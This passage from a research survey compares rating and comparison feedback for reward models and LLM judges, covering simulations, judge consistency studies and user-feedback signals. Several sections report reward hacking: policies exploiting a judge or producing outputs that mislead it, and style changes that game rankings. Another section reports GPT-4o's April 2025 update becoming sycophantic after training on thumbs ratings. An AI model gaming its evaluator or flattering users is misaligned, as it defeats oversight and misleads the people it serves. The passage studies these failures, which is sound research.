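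The Bradley-Terry models did better on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench they scored slightly below their own base models and 8 to 9 points below PaTaRM. On the hardest RM-Bench pairs, the 8B PaTaRM model scored 74.7% and the 8B Bradley-Terry model scored 56.2%. PaTaRM writes out an assessment before scoring, while the Bradley-Terry models output a number directly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

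Jian and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses. When a small Qwen3 model wrote the responses, the 8B PaTaRM's choices won 20.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons against a reference model, compared with 14.7% for the Bradley-Terry model's choices and 14.2% for random ones. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote them, both reward models' choices won 59.9%. Producing scores gave PaTaRM no consistent advantage on MT-Bench, where the judge rates responses. The 14B PaTaRM scored slightly lower than its Bradley-Terry counterpart with the small generator (7.59 against 7.72) and slightly higher with GPT-4o-mini (9.16 against 9.09).

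PaTaRM's scores look like ratings, but its reinforcement learning depends only on score differences within a pair. If an 8 means the same thing across prompts, that consistency must come from the base model and the initial supervised training. RewardBench and RM-Bench consist of preference pairs, so neither can test whether people who rate a response by itself would also give it an 8.

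## Six simulated feedback formats with a known true reward

When reward models trained on different human feedback formats disagree, the cause can be noise, the training loss or a real difference in what people express. These causes are hard to separate because nobody knows the true preferences. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true reward, generates feedback from it in several formats, and checks whether each trained model recovers it. Most of this work comes from robotics and simulated control, where the response is a movement rather than text. These simulations assume that a single reward produces the feedback in every format.

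### Feedback as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state this assumption in general form. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice *c* from a set of options *C*. Each option corresponds to a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions that a robot goes through. They write ψ(*c*) for the trajectory that belongs to option *c*. People choose options with higher rewards more often:

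P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp( β · *r*(ψ(*c*)) ) / Σ exp( β · *r*(ψ(*c′*)) ), summed over all options *c′* in *C*.

Here β is a noise parameter, unrelated to the penalty strength that had the same symbol earlier. At β = 0 people choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown, so the formula reduces to σ( β · [*r*₁ − *r*₂] ), which is the Bradley-Terry model when β is 1.

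To give a correction, a person pushes a robot arm while it moves. The options are all the pushes the person could have made, and each push corresponds to the original trajectory bent smoothly through the arm's new position. In a simpler version, the only options are the original trajectory and the improved one, so a correction is a comparison in which the person supplies the preferred trajectory.

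A person giving a demonstration shows the robot what to do, choosing from all the trajectories they could have shown. This much larger set of options makes demonstrations more sensitive to noise. Suppose a robot has 100 possible routes, one with a reward of 2 and the others with a reward of 0. At β = 1, a person comparing the best route with another one picks it 88% of the time, but a person giving a demonstration shows it only 7% of the time. At β = 5, the person demonstrates the best route 99.6% of the time.

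Jeon and colleagues also fit praise and punishment into the formula by treating each as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. A negative reaction then means that the behaviour was worse than expected, though it may still have been good.

### A noise parameter for each format

If a developer assumes the wrong β for a single format, every inferred reward gap is wrong by the same factor, but the options stay in the same order. The error is more serious when the developer combines formats with different amounts of noise. Suppose people use comparisons, which they answer reliably, to teach a robot to keep off a rug, and use corrections with an awkward joystick to teach it to take the faster route. The developer assumes β = 1 for both formats.

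| | Keeping off the rug (comparisons) | Going faster (corrections) |
|---|---|---|
| True reward gap | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| True β | 2 | 0.5 |
| How often people choose the better option | 88% | 68% |
| Gap inferred with β = 1 | 2.0 | 0.75 |

Under the true reward, a fast route across the rug is better than a slow route around it by 0.5. The inferred reward favors the slow route by 1.25, and more data would only make the developer more confident in that wrong ranking. The error arose because the developer mistook a difference in noise for a difference in importance, even though people had one consistent reward throughout.

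Researchers often leave β out, which sets it to 1, or give all formats the same value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) instead estimated β separately for each format in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They gave a person a known reward to pursue, collected feedback, and chose the β that made that feedback most probable. They tested this on demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops in small grid worlds, with 20 pieces of calibration feedback per format and 5 more for learning a new reward. When the simulated people were very noisy, the estimated β led to much better learned rewards than the default of 1, and did about as well as the true β.

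Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly picks an option that is worse by 1 under the true reward, and the learner is comparing the true reward with a rival that rates the same option better by 1. The learner treats that choice as e^β times as likely under the rival, which is 2.7 times at β = 1 and 148 times at β = 5. A learner that overestimates β assumes too little noise and can therefore reject the true reward after one mistake, while one that underestimates β learns more cautiously.

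However, a noise parameter cannot correct every systematic bias. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, who attended mostly to the most intense moments, or who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Estimating β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism, and it often did much worse than a learner with a perfect model of the bias. This limits the method's usefulness for human ratings and comparisons. If people favour longer answers when they see two side by side, a lower β weakens the influence of all their comparisons without removing the preference for length.

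The researchers also ran a small study in which seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Estimating β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which format to ask for. But the researchers told participants which reward to pursue, so the study measured how accurately people express a given goal in each format, not whether their own preferences stay the same across formats.

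### Generating six formats from one reward

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, applied the idea on a larger scale. They used ten simulated control tasks, each with a built-in reward. Six involve moving a simulated body, one involves sweeping an object into a hole with a robot arm, and three involve driving. For each task, they trained several expert policies on the true reward and kept the best four. They then sampled behaviour from 20 checkpoints saved during training, so the data ranged from clumsy to skilled.

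They cut this behaviour into segments of at most 50 steps and generated feedback from 10,000 segments. Two of the formats describe kinds of situation instead of whole segments, so for these they grouped similar situation-action pairs into 10,000 clusters.

| Format | How Metz and colleagues simulated it | How they fitted the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Divided the range of segment returns (total discounted rewards) into ten equal bins, scored 1 to 10 | Regression loss on the segment's summed reward |
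| Comparison | Preferred the segment with the higher return, and dropped pairs with nearly equal returns | Bradley-Terry loss |
| Demonstration | Took the best segment that the experts produced from a saved starting point | Bradley-Terry loss, with the demonstration preferred to random behaviour |
| Correction | Paired the original segment with a better expert segment from the same starting point | Bradley-Terry loss, with the expert segment preferred |
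| Description | Gave each cluster the average reward of its members | Regression loss on single steps |
| Descriptive preference | Preferred the cluster with the higher average reward | Bradley-Terry loss |

Ratings do not quite fit the choice formula. In the formal account by Metz and colleagues, all ten possible scores for a segment correspond to the same segment, so the formula would make every score equally likely regardless of the reward. Metz and colleagues instead require the segment's reward to equal its rating, which the regression loss implements. This adds an assumption about how people use a scale, and much of the doubt about human ratings concerns that assumption.

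The formats also differ in how much information they contain about the true reward. A rating summarises up to 50 steps in one number, while a description gives an average reward for one specific kind of step. If descriptions produce better reward models, the reason may simply be this extra detail. Few human annotators could supply 10,000 accurate averages of this kind, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be hard to collect.

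Demonstrations and corrections have the opposite problem, because they come from imperfect expert policies rather than directly from the true reward. In the walking task Walker2d, the four experts that the researchers kept had average returns from 3,717 to 5,860. Such imperfection is realistic in one respect, since human demonstrations are often poor because robots are hard to operate remotely and have many joints to control, as Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*.

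### Learned rewards and trained policies

Metz and colleagues compared each learned reward with the true one on separate validation data. In the six movement tasks, models trained on ratings, comparisons, descriptions and descriptive preferences mostly correlated highly with the true reward. Models trained on demonstrations and corrections diverged more from it.

Learned rewards that correlate highly with the true reward must also correlate with each other. By arithmetic, two models that each correlate with it at 0.9 must correlate with each other at 0.62 or higher, and at 0.95 the minimum is 0.80. The agreement between rating-trained and comparison-trained models is therefore unsurprising, since the researchers computed both formats from the same returns.

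The researchers then trained new policies on each learned reward and measured the true return. In three tasks, some formats matched the experts, but in others, such as Swimmer and Ant, policies trained on any of the formats did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best policies, with exceptions such as Swimmer, where demonstrations did better. Other formats matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Comparisons did relatively well with little feedback, while the performance of ratings and descriptions dropped more. That test may be unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the researchers computed the rating bins and clusters on the full dataset before removing items.

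To simulate errors, Metz and colleagues perturbed the reward values. A comparison flipped if the perturbed returns reversed its order, so pairs with similar returns flipped most often. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded situations and actions. In the two tasks they discuss in detail, noise reduced the correlation with the true reward more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. The correlation for demonstrations started lower and fell less.

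Policies were often less sensitive to noise than the reward models. Moderate noise sometimes improved returns, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that the noise made the models less likely to fit tiny differences between similar segments. However, the tests covered only random errors, not consistent biases. They also used comparable noise levels for all formats, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' participants were much more reliable in comparisons than in demonstrations.

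Averaging the six reward models gave mixed results. Metz and colleagues standardised the rewards before averaging them, because the models' outputs were on different scales. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the average matched the best single format. In Walker2d, it did no better than the typical single format and sometimes did worse. Giving more weight to models with less uncertain predictions did not resolve the problem.

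An earlier experiment on HalfCheetah suggests that it matters which formats are combined. Every pair that excluded corrections, the weakest format there, did better than either format alone, and adding corrections to larger combinations made them worse. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models, but it cannot help much if one model consistently rewards the wrong thing. With human feedback, if ratings and comparisons expressed different preferences, their average might also match neither.

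### Why correlation did not predict return

Across formats and tasks, Metz and colleagues found no strong relationship between a learned reward's correlation with the true reward and the return of the policy trained on it. In Ant, a four-legged running task, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true reward, but the policies did poorly. In Humanoid, which uses a human-like body, the correlations were lower than in the other movement tasks, yet policies came close to expert performance, most clearly when the reward was learned from demonstrations.

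The table gives an invented example of how both results can occur. The validation data contain the first four behaviours, but a policy can also discover the fifth.

| Behaviour | True reward | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Standing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Walking | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Running | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Sliding on its back (not in the data) | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Correlation on the first four | | 1.00 | 0.20 |
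| True reward of the behaviour the model scores highest | | 1 | 6 |

Model C is perfect on the validation data, but a policy trained on it learns to slide. Model D ranks the poor behaviours badly but gives the highest reward to running, which is all the policy needs. A model trained to score demonstrations above random behaviour could plausibly resemble Model D, because it learns to recognise expert behaviour but gets little training in ranking mediocre attempts. Metz and colleagues say that their learned rewards are well defined only for the kinds of behaviour in the data, but they don't establish that this caused the failure in Ant.

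Correlation can also be low between two rewards that encourage the same behaviour. One reward might give 10 points when a robot reaches its goal, and another might give 1 point for each of ten steps towards it. The two differ at almost every step, but both total 10 points when the robot reaches the goal.

A test that stops at label agreement can therefore be wrong in both directions, because it would pass Model C and fail Model D.

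The problem is probably smaller for language models than in Ant, though it doesn't disappear, because the usual RLHF penalty keeps a policy close to its starting model and the control policies had no such penalty. Best-of-n stays even closer to familiar responses, which fits the *RewardBench 2* results. Comparing Ant with Humanoid also mixes reward quality with differences between the tasks, since small reward errors may do more damage in one than in the other. A fairer test would produce many rewards of varying accuracy within one task and compare the resulting policies.

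### How far each format narrows the possible rewards

Feedback formats that express the same reward can differ in how many wrong rewards they rule out. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026), Larian, Lin and colleagues measured this for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They assume that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of its features and that the person never makes a mistake. Each piece of feedback then excludes all the weights that would have made another choice better. They measure ambiguity by the share of possible weights that remains.

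Suppose three routes have speed and cleanliness values of (1, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 0). If a person demonstrates the first route, it must be at least as good as the other two. The weight on speed must then be at least zero, and the weight on cleanliness must be at least as large as the weight on speed. These conditions leave 12.5% of all directions in which the weights could point, while a single comparison leaves 50%. The demonstration leaves open which of the two rejected routes is better. If the person also says they prefer (0, 1) to (2, 0), the remaining share falls to 7.4%.

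In a small grid world with two features, Larian and colleagues found the same pattern. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every budget from 1 to 20 queries. Comparisons left much more at first but nearly matched demonstrations by 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off with much more ambiguity remaining. With unlimited feedback, however, comparisons left the fewest candidate rewards, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

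The proof that comparisons are better with unlimited data is less informative than it sounds. Larian and colleagues allow comparisons between any two trajectories, so comparisons can reproduce every constraint that the other formats supply. The proof that they do strictly better assumes that at least one comparison adds a constraint that the other format doesn't already imply. For corrections, that extra constraint comes from comparing trajectories with different starting points. But annotators of chatbot responses normally compare answers to the same prompt, which is equivalent to a shared starting point. Under that restriction, unlimited comparisons and unlimited corrections would rule out the same rewards.

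The advantage of demonstrations on small budgets depends on people not making mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative format when people were highly reliable, but comparisons were more informative when people were noisy, even with the same β for both formats. This is because a noisy demonstrator, as in the 100-route example, has many more ways to go wrong than someone making a comparison.

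The choice of queries also affects the learned reward. In a second set of grid worlds, which contained lava, Larian and colleagues chose queries at random and found that emergency stops produced a better learned reward than comparisons did. People pressed stop just before the robot entered the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. Even unlimited feedback in one layout could fail to distinguish rewards that another layout would have separated. When two formats produce different reward models, the difference may therefore come from the items annotators saw in each.

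### What one shared reward leaves out

All these simulations build in the assumption, stated by Jeon and colleagues, that one reward underlies every feedback format. Metz and colleagues' simulated ratings and comparisons can disagree only because of the coarse bins, the dropped pairs or the added noise, so high agreement between them is not evidence that people's ratings and comparisons share one reward. We also can't use the simulations to determine whether the flips that Bansal and colleagues found in human judgements reflect more than noise.

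The simulations provide a baseline for interpreting human data. Demonstrations and corrections produced rewards that diverged from the others, even though all six formats were based on the same true reward. A similar divergence between models trained on human demonstrations and human ratings would therefore not prove that people's preferences had changed with the format.

Researchers could also simulate formats that follow different rules. Metz and colleagues explored one in an appendix, citing evidence that people rate behaviour relative to their expectations. They rated a segment by how far its reward fell short of what an expert would have collected from the same start, instead of by the reward itself. Suppose a robot about to fall collects 20 points, as an expert would have, and a robot already running at full speed collects 60 where an expert would have collected 100. If we ignore what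 happens after the segments end, the first robot gets the higher rating but the second has the higher return. The two rules gave nearly the same results in most of the movement tasks, and the main experiments used returns.

For chatbot responses, this rule would not explain why people reverse their preference between two answers to the same prompt. The expectation depends only on the prompt, so, like the shift that Lee and colleagues studied, it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Simulating a reversal would require a rule that changes the answers' relative scores, such as a penalty for omissions that annotators notice only when they see both answers. Estimating the size of that penalty would require data from people who judged the same answers both separately and side by side.

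## Language models asked to rate and to compare the same responses

Developers can train a policy without a separate reward model by using the verdicts of a language model, called an LLM judge, as the reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes how to do this with either scores or comparisons. If the judge scores responses, each score is the reward. If it compares them, covering every pair among eight responses takes 28 comparisons. Another method takes only seven: the judge compares one response, the pivot, with each of the others, and the pivot's reward is its average over those comparisons. Neither method fits a reward model to the judge's verdicts, so any difference between the formats directly affects the rewards used to train the policy.

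LLM judges also make the effect of format easier to study. The same model can both rate and compare responses, as GPT-3.5 did in the 2023 study, which keeps the annotator constant. Researchers can repeat a question 50 times at little cost. But the prompt and the way the responses are presented still differ between the formats.

### Conflicts between a judge's scores and its comparisons

*TrustJudge* measures how often ratings and comparisons conflict. The researchers collected 10,800 pairs of responses from a range of models to prompts from MT-Bench and Arena Hard. Each judge scored the responses from 1 to 5 and compared each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. If the winner changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie. They counted a conflict whenever the two formats gave different results, including when one gave a tie and the other a winner.

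| Judge | Conflicts, five-point score | Conflicts, expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

The relevant comparison for these rates is GPT-3.5's 58% rate of disagreement with itself, not its 8.9% flip rate. They are lower than 58%, probably in part because the TrustJudge responses came from many models and covered all score levels evenly, which makes the pairs easier to judge.

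The last column replaces the printed score with an expected score, which is the average of all possible scores weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose the judge gives one response a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5, and another a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 3. It would normally print 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.3 and 3.7. The researchers also had the judge use a 100-point scale and converted the result back to five points. For the 70B Llama, expected scores on the original scale alone lowered the conflict rate to 17.1%.

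Breaking ties at random would also reduce conflicts, because it would resolve half of the cases in which the scores tied and the comparison had a winner. Fewer conflicts therefore don't prove that the decimals contain useful information. For the 70B Llama, random tie-breaking could produce the whole reduction if about 17 of the original 23 points were conflicts of this kind. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compares probability-weighted scores with ten-point scores whose ties were broken at random. The probability-weighted scores matched or beat the ten-point scores, by up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy on pairwise benchmarks, so the decimals do contain some information about which response is better.

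Developers can also train a judge in both formats. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) lists several attempts. FairJudge uses labels in both formats for the same item, Prometheus 2 merges two models, each trained on one format, and PaTaRM learns from pairs how to score. Such training may make a judge's scores and comparisons agree more often, but agreement alone doesn't show that either is right.

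### When responses differ only in style

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested language model judges on responses of equal quality. Each of the 400 prompts had a question and three formatting instructions, such as to reply in exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote a response that followed all three, then rewrote it in a more assertive, wordy or flattering style. A program checked that the responses followed the instructions. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting instructions, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges scored each response from 1 to 7 and also compared the two responses in both orders, with the option to call a tie.

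The second test used chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred. They then had another model restyle the losing answer without changing its content, and counted how often the restyled answer won.

| Judge | Ties on equal responses, scoring | Ties on equal responses, comparing | Restyled loser wins, scoring | Restyled loser wins, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
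| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, restyling reversed about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of the verdicts based on scores. All three styles had almost the same effect. Larger judges were no more resistant to restyling than smaller ones.

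Style may not account for all of the 35%. The experiment had no neutral rewrite as a control, and any rewording might reverse a close verdict. The model that restyled the answers was also much newer than those that wrote them, so it may have improved weak answers despite its instructions.

Some of the stability of the scores may come from rounding. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the seven possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as in TrustJudge. Such averages are rarely identical, so ties on up to 93% of pairs suggest that the researchers rounded them. If a judge gave an assertive answer an extra 0.2 points, rounding would usually hide the difference. Finer scores might show the same bias that appears in comparisons, but the researchers did not test this.

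But the scores did reflect differences in quality. In a third test, one response followed all the instructions and the other broke one, two or three of them. The models usually identified the better response in both formats. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of scores hardly changed.

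Tripathi and colleagues did not train a policy, but their results suggest what one would learn from each kind of feedback. If the reward came from comparisons, an assertive answer would beat an equally good plain one, so the policy could raise its reward through tone alone, and might do so even while breaking an instruction. An assertive tone would help much less if the reward came from scores. The policy would then benefit from anything that makes an answer look excellent when judged alone, and it would stop learning once all its answers received the same score.

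The researchers showed that a ranking of models can be gamed this way. They made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and had the judges evaluate them again. Those three models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but much less in one based on scores.

### Unstable verdicts and close pairs

A judge can also be unreliable without favouring any style. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models each compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times, with the order of the answers randomised. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about a third of the pairs got the same verdict every time. But for each judge, 8 of the 29 pairs had rates above 20%. One pair reached 56%, above the 50% limit for a choice between two options, because judges could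 also declare a tie.

The paper attributes many of these winners to the forced choice, because the mean scores were close and did not differ significantly. But the significance test pooled all 29 questions to check whether one model's answers scored higher overall, and it would find no difference if each model wrote the better answer about half the time.

Based on the published figures, averaging many scores probably does separate some pairs of answers that differ in quality. Repeated scores of one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the two answers in every pair were equally good, the average gap between their 50-score means would be about 0.10 points. The observed gaps were larger, at 0.19 and 0.36. A single score can't separate these pairs reliably because its margin of error is about 1.2 points.

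Removing the randomness from the judges' output reduced the rate of unusual verdicts to 2.8% and 7.9%. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases. A different format always requires a different prompt, so some conflicts between scores and comparisons would appear on close pairs even if format itself had no effect, though 20 cases are too few to estimate how many.

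Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that this instability matters little if the aim is to rank items from many comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an item with a slightly higher true reward than another should still lose to it almost half the time, so a loss barely affects the estimated ranking. A wrong verdict distorts the ranking much more when the gap in true reward is large.

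One study tested six small judges, including two GPT-5.4 models, on two sets of 200 texts that people had already evaluated: school reading passages and student essays. On the reading passages, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the two texts swapped places, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across all twelve combinations of judge and dataset, consistency correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90 for the quarter of pairs furthest apart, but at only 0.25 for the closest quarter. With twelve data points, the second figure is very uncertain.

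Brocai and Becker also checked for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so frequent cycles would make conflicts between formats unavoidable. The rate of cycles rounded to 0.0% for every judge. Most violations of transitivity involved ties, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A ranking by score can therefore agree with nearly all the winners in these comparisons.

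The argument applies only partly to reward, because best-of-n selection depends on close pairs among the top candidates. Errors on those pairs may also be systematic. When GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict on the reading passages, it chose the text shown first 97% of the time. Brocai and Becker could cancel that bias by showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order does not cancel a preference for assertive answers, because an answer keeps its tone in either position. Brocai and Becker tested only comparisons, so their results don't show whether scores would rank the texts better.

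### Agreement with people and the treatment of ties

In a test against human preferences, language models did much better when they compared responses than when they scored them separately. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, collected 3,725 human-labelled pairs covering text, images, video, audio and three-dimensional objects. Three annotators judged each pair by a stated criterion, such as whether a response discourages unethical behaviour, and could declare a tie. Gemma 3 4B predicted 66.6% of the labels by comparing responses and 37.6% by scoring them. The gap was between 18 and 20 percentage points for five other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which predicted 71.6% by comparing and 53.3% by scoring.

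The way ties were handled probably explains much of this gap. Gemma's 66.6% is the mean of two accuracies that the paper also reports separately, 61.3% with human ties included and 71.9% without them. A judge that picked winners at random would score a little under 50% on this combined measure. Gemma's 37.6% is well below that, which is hard to explain unless equal scores counted as errors when people had preferred one response.

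Suppose a judge's scores tie on half of the pairs for which people named a winner, and it is right on 72% of the rest. Its accuracy is 36% if ties count as errors and 61% if a random choice breaks each tie. A judge that compares the responses directly and is right on 72% of all the pairs would lead by 36 points under the first rule and by 11 under the second.

Published results show the same effect. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Llama 70B rated responses on a five-point scale and gave the higher score to the one GPT-4 preferred on 50.1% of pairs. This figure is low mostly because the scores tied on another 42.5% of pairs; they contradicted GPT-4 on only 7.4%. When the scores differed, they agreed with GPT-4 87% of the time. Breaking ties at random would raise overall agreement to 71%.

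Comparison can still be more accurate than scoring when ties are treated fairly. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judges evaluated descriptions of a simulated spacecraft landing, and a tie counted as half a correct answer, the average result of breaking ties at random. Both judges were more accurate when they compared than when they scored. The stronger judge was 1.4 points more accurate than the weaker one at comparing but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring, because it gave mostly very high or very low scores and half of its pairs tied. The simulation's reward determined the correct answers, so this experiment does not measure agreement with people.

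Ties are an even bigger problem when a judge has to select one response. Landesberg found that in 99% of sets of four chatbot responses, at least two tied for the highest GPT-5 score. A best-of-four policy would then have to choose among the tied responses at random.

### Do the studies conflict?

The studies that seem to recommend opposite formats measured different things. Tripathi and colleagues measured how well judgments resisted the influence of style, *The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how stable judgments were when repeated, and Jin and colleagues measured how often judgments agreed with human choices. Much of the apparent conflict disappears if comparisons respond to smaller differences between responses than scores do.

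Suppose a judge perceives a slight difference in each of 100 pairs, too small to change a rounded score. The responses differ in quality in 80 pairs and only in tone in the other 20. If the judge compares the responses, it picks the better one in the 80 pairs and chooses by tone in the 20. If it scores them, all 100 pairs tie, so it misses the differences in quality but also ignores those in tone. Tripathi and colleagues' first test contained only pairs of the second kind, while people had named a winner in most of Jin and colleagues' pairs.

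The better format may therefore change during training. Early on, a policy's responses may vary a lot in quality, and comparisons would provide more information. Later, most responses may be about equally good and differ mainly in style, so comparisons would increasingly reward style. No study here measured this shift.

Agreement with human choices also doesn't show that a judge is unaffected by style. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people, too, favour assertive responses, so a judge could predict human comparisons partly because it has the same bias. Jin and colleagues reduced this risk by giving annotators a specific criterion for each pair, whereas asking only which response is better would not reduce it.

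### Policies trained with each kind of judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the judge's format during policy training. The researchers first trained policies with judges that scored single responses. In a smaller follow-up, they used the same general procedure to train judges that compared two responses, then trained Llama 3.1 8B policies with those judges.

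The main result was the same whether the training judge scored responses or compared them. When that judge did not write out its reasoning, the policy learned to exploit its weaknesses and did poorly under a stronger judge used for evaluation. When the training judge did reason, the policy did well under the stronger judge, but by learning to produce outputs that misled that judge. Scoring therefore did not protect against exploitation, even though it was resistant to style in the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues. Training with a comparing judge also took about six times as long as training with a scoring judge.

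The follow-up tested its policies on Arena-Hard-V2, which uses comparisons, and did not also have people or a judge score the answers individually. The experiment therefore does not show whether the effect of the feedback format used in training depends on the format used in evaluation.

In a narrower test in *TrustJudge*, the researchers used either five-point scores or expected scores on a 100-point scale to select pairs for training policies with direct preference optimisation. A GPT-4o judge then evaluated the policies by comparison. Expected scores raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.9% to 24.2% for a Llama model and from 15.1% to 18.8% for a Qwen model.

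Corrected for answer length, the gains were only 1.4 and 1.7 points. With 805 test questions, gains of that size could easily be due to chance. The drop suggests that the policies trained on finer scores wrote longer answers. This would be consistent with finer scores revealing a judge's stylistic preferences as well as real differences in quality.

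## Reactions from deployed users as a training signal and as a test

Paid annotators and LLM judges evaluate responses at a developer's request, but chatbot users sometimes react without being asked, with a thumbs-up, a heart or a complaint in their next message. Developers have used these reactions both as a reward for training and as a test of new models. A reaction is closer to a rating than to a comparison, because the user normally sees only one response. But it differs from an annotator's rating, and some of the differences can cause a reward model to learn the wrong preferences even if users and annotators have the same ones.

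### Missing reactions and different purposes

Most users don't react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users give a heart to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. Written complaints are more common. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 17% contained negative feedback on the previous response, 1% contained positive feedback and 82% contained neither.

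A missing reaction is weak evidence about whether the user was satisfied. Suppose a dry, correct answer satisfies 90% of users, and 1 in 1,000 satisfied users clicks a heart button. A warm but vague answer satisfies 60%, but 3 in 1,000 satisfied users click. The dry answer gets hearts from 0.09% of its users and the warm one from 0.18%. A reward model trained to predict hearts would score the warm answer twice as high, although the dry one satisfied more users. More data would not fix this, because the error comes from which users choose to react.

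Users also have different aims from annotators, who follow guidelines. Peng and colleagues found that users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. They corrected about 572 labels based on such complaints, or 0.3% of a dataset of 186,000. Without that correction, their smaller reward model's accuracy on pairs where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

A user may also know something that an annotator does not. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The complaint is accurate for that user, but a reward model shouldn't learn from it that all pasta recipes should be vegan. When a language model screened complaints from real conversations, it classified only 47.9% as ones that would apply to everyone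 who asked the same question.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those already used in reinforcement learning. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

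Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals and later called this the wrong decision.

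The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had been trained on. If that training made the model more agreeable, and users give agreeable responses a thumbs-up, the test would show an improvement.

The evidence doesn't show that comparisons would have revealed the problems that thumbs ratings didn't reveal. OpenAI's A/B tests record both thumbs ratings and which response users prefer side by side, but the company doesn't report the two separately or say what its main reward signal was trained on. Comparisons can also favour flattery, as Tripathi and colleagues found with LLM judges.

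OpenAI is sure that the model became sycophantic and that its tests missed this, but much less sure of the cause. In its "early assessment", each change "may have played a part". It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account reports a training run without the thumbs signal, which would show how much that signal contributed.

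OpenAI's explanation is at least arithmetically plausible. Suppose the main signal favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and three changes each shift the total by 0.4 points towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 points after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points after all three. This would fit OpenAI's remark that the changes looked beneficial individually.

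### Training on hearts

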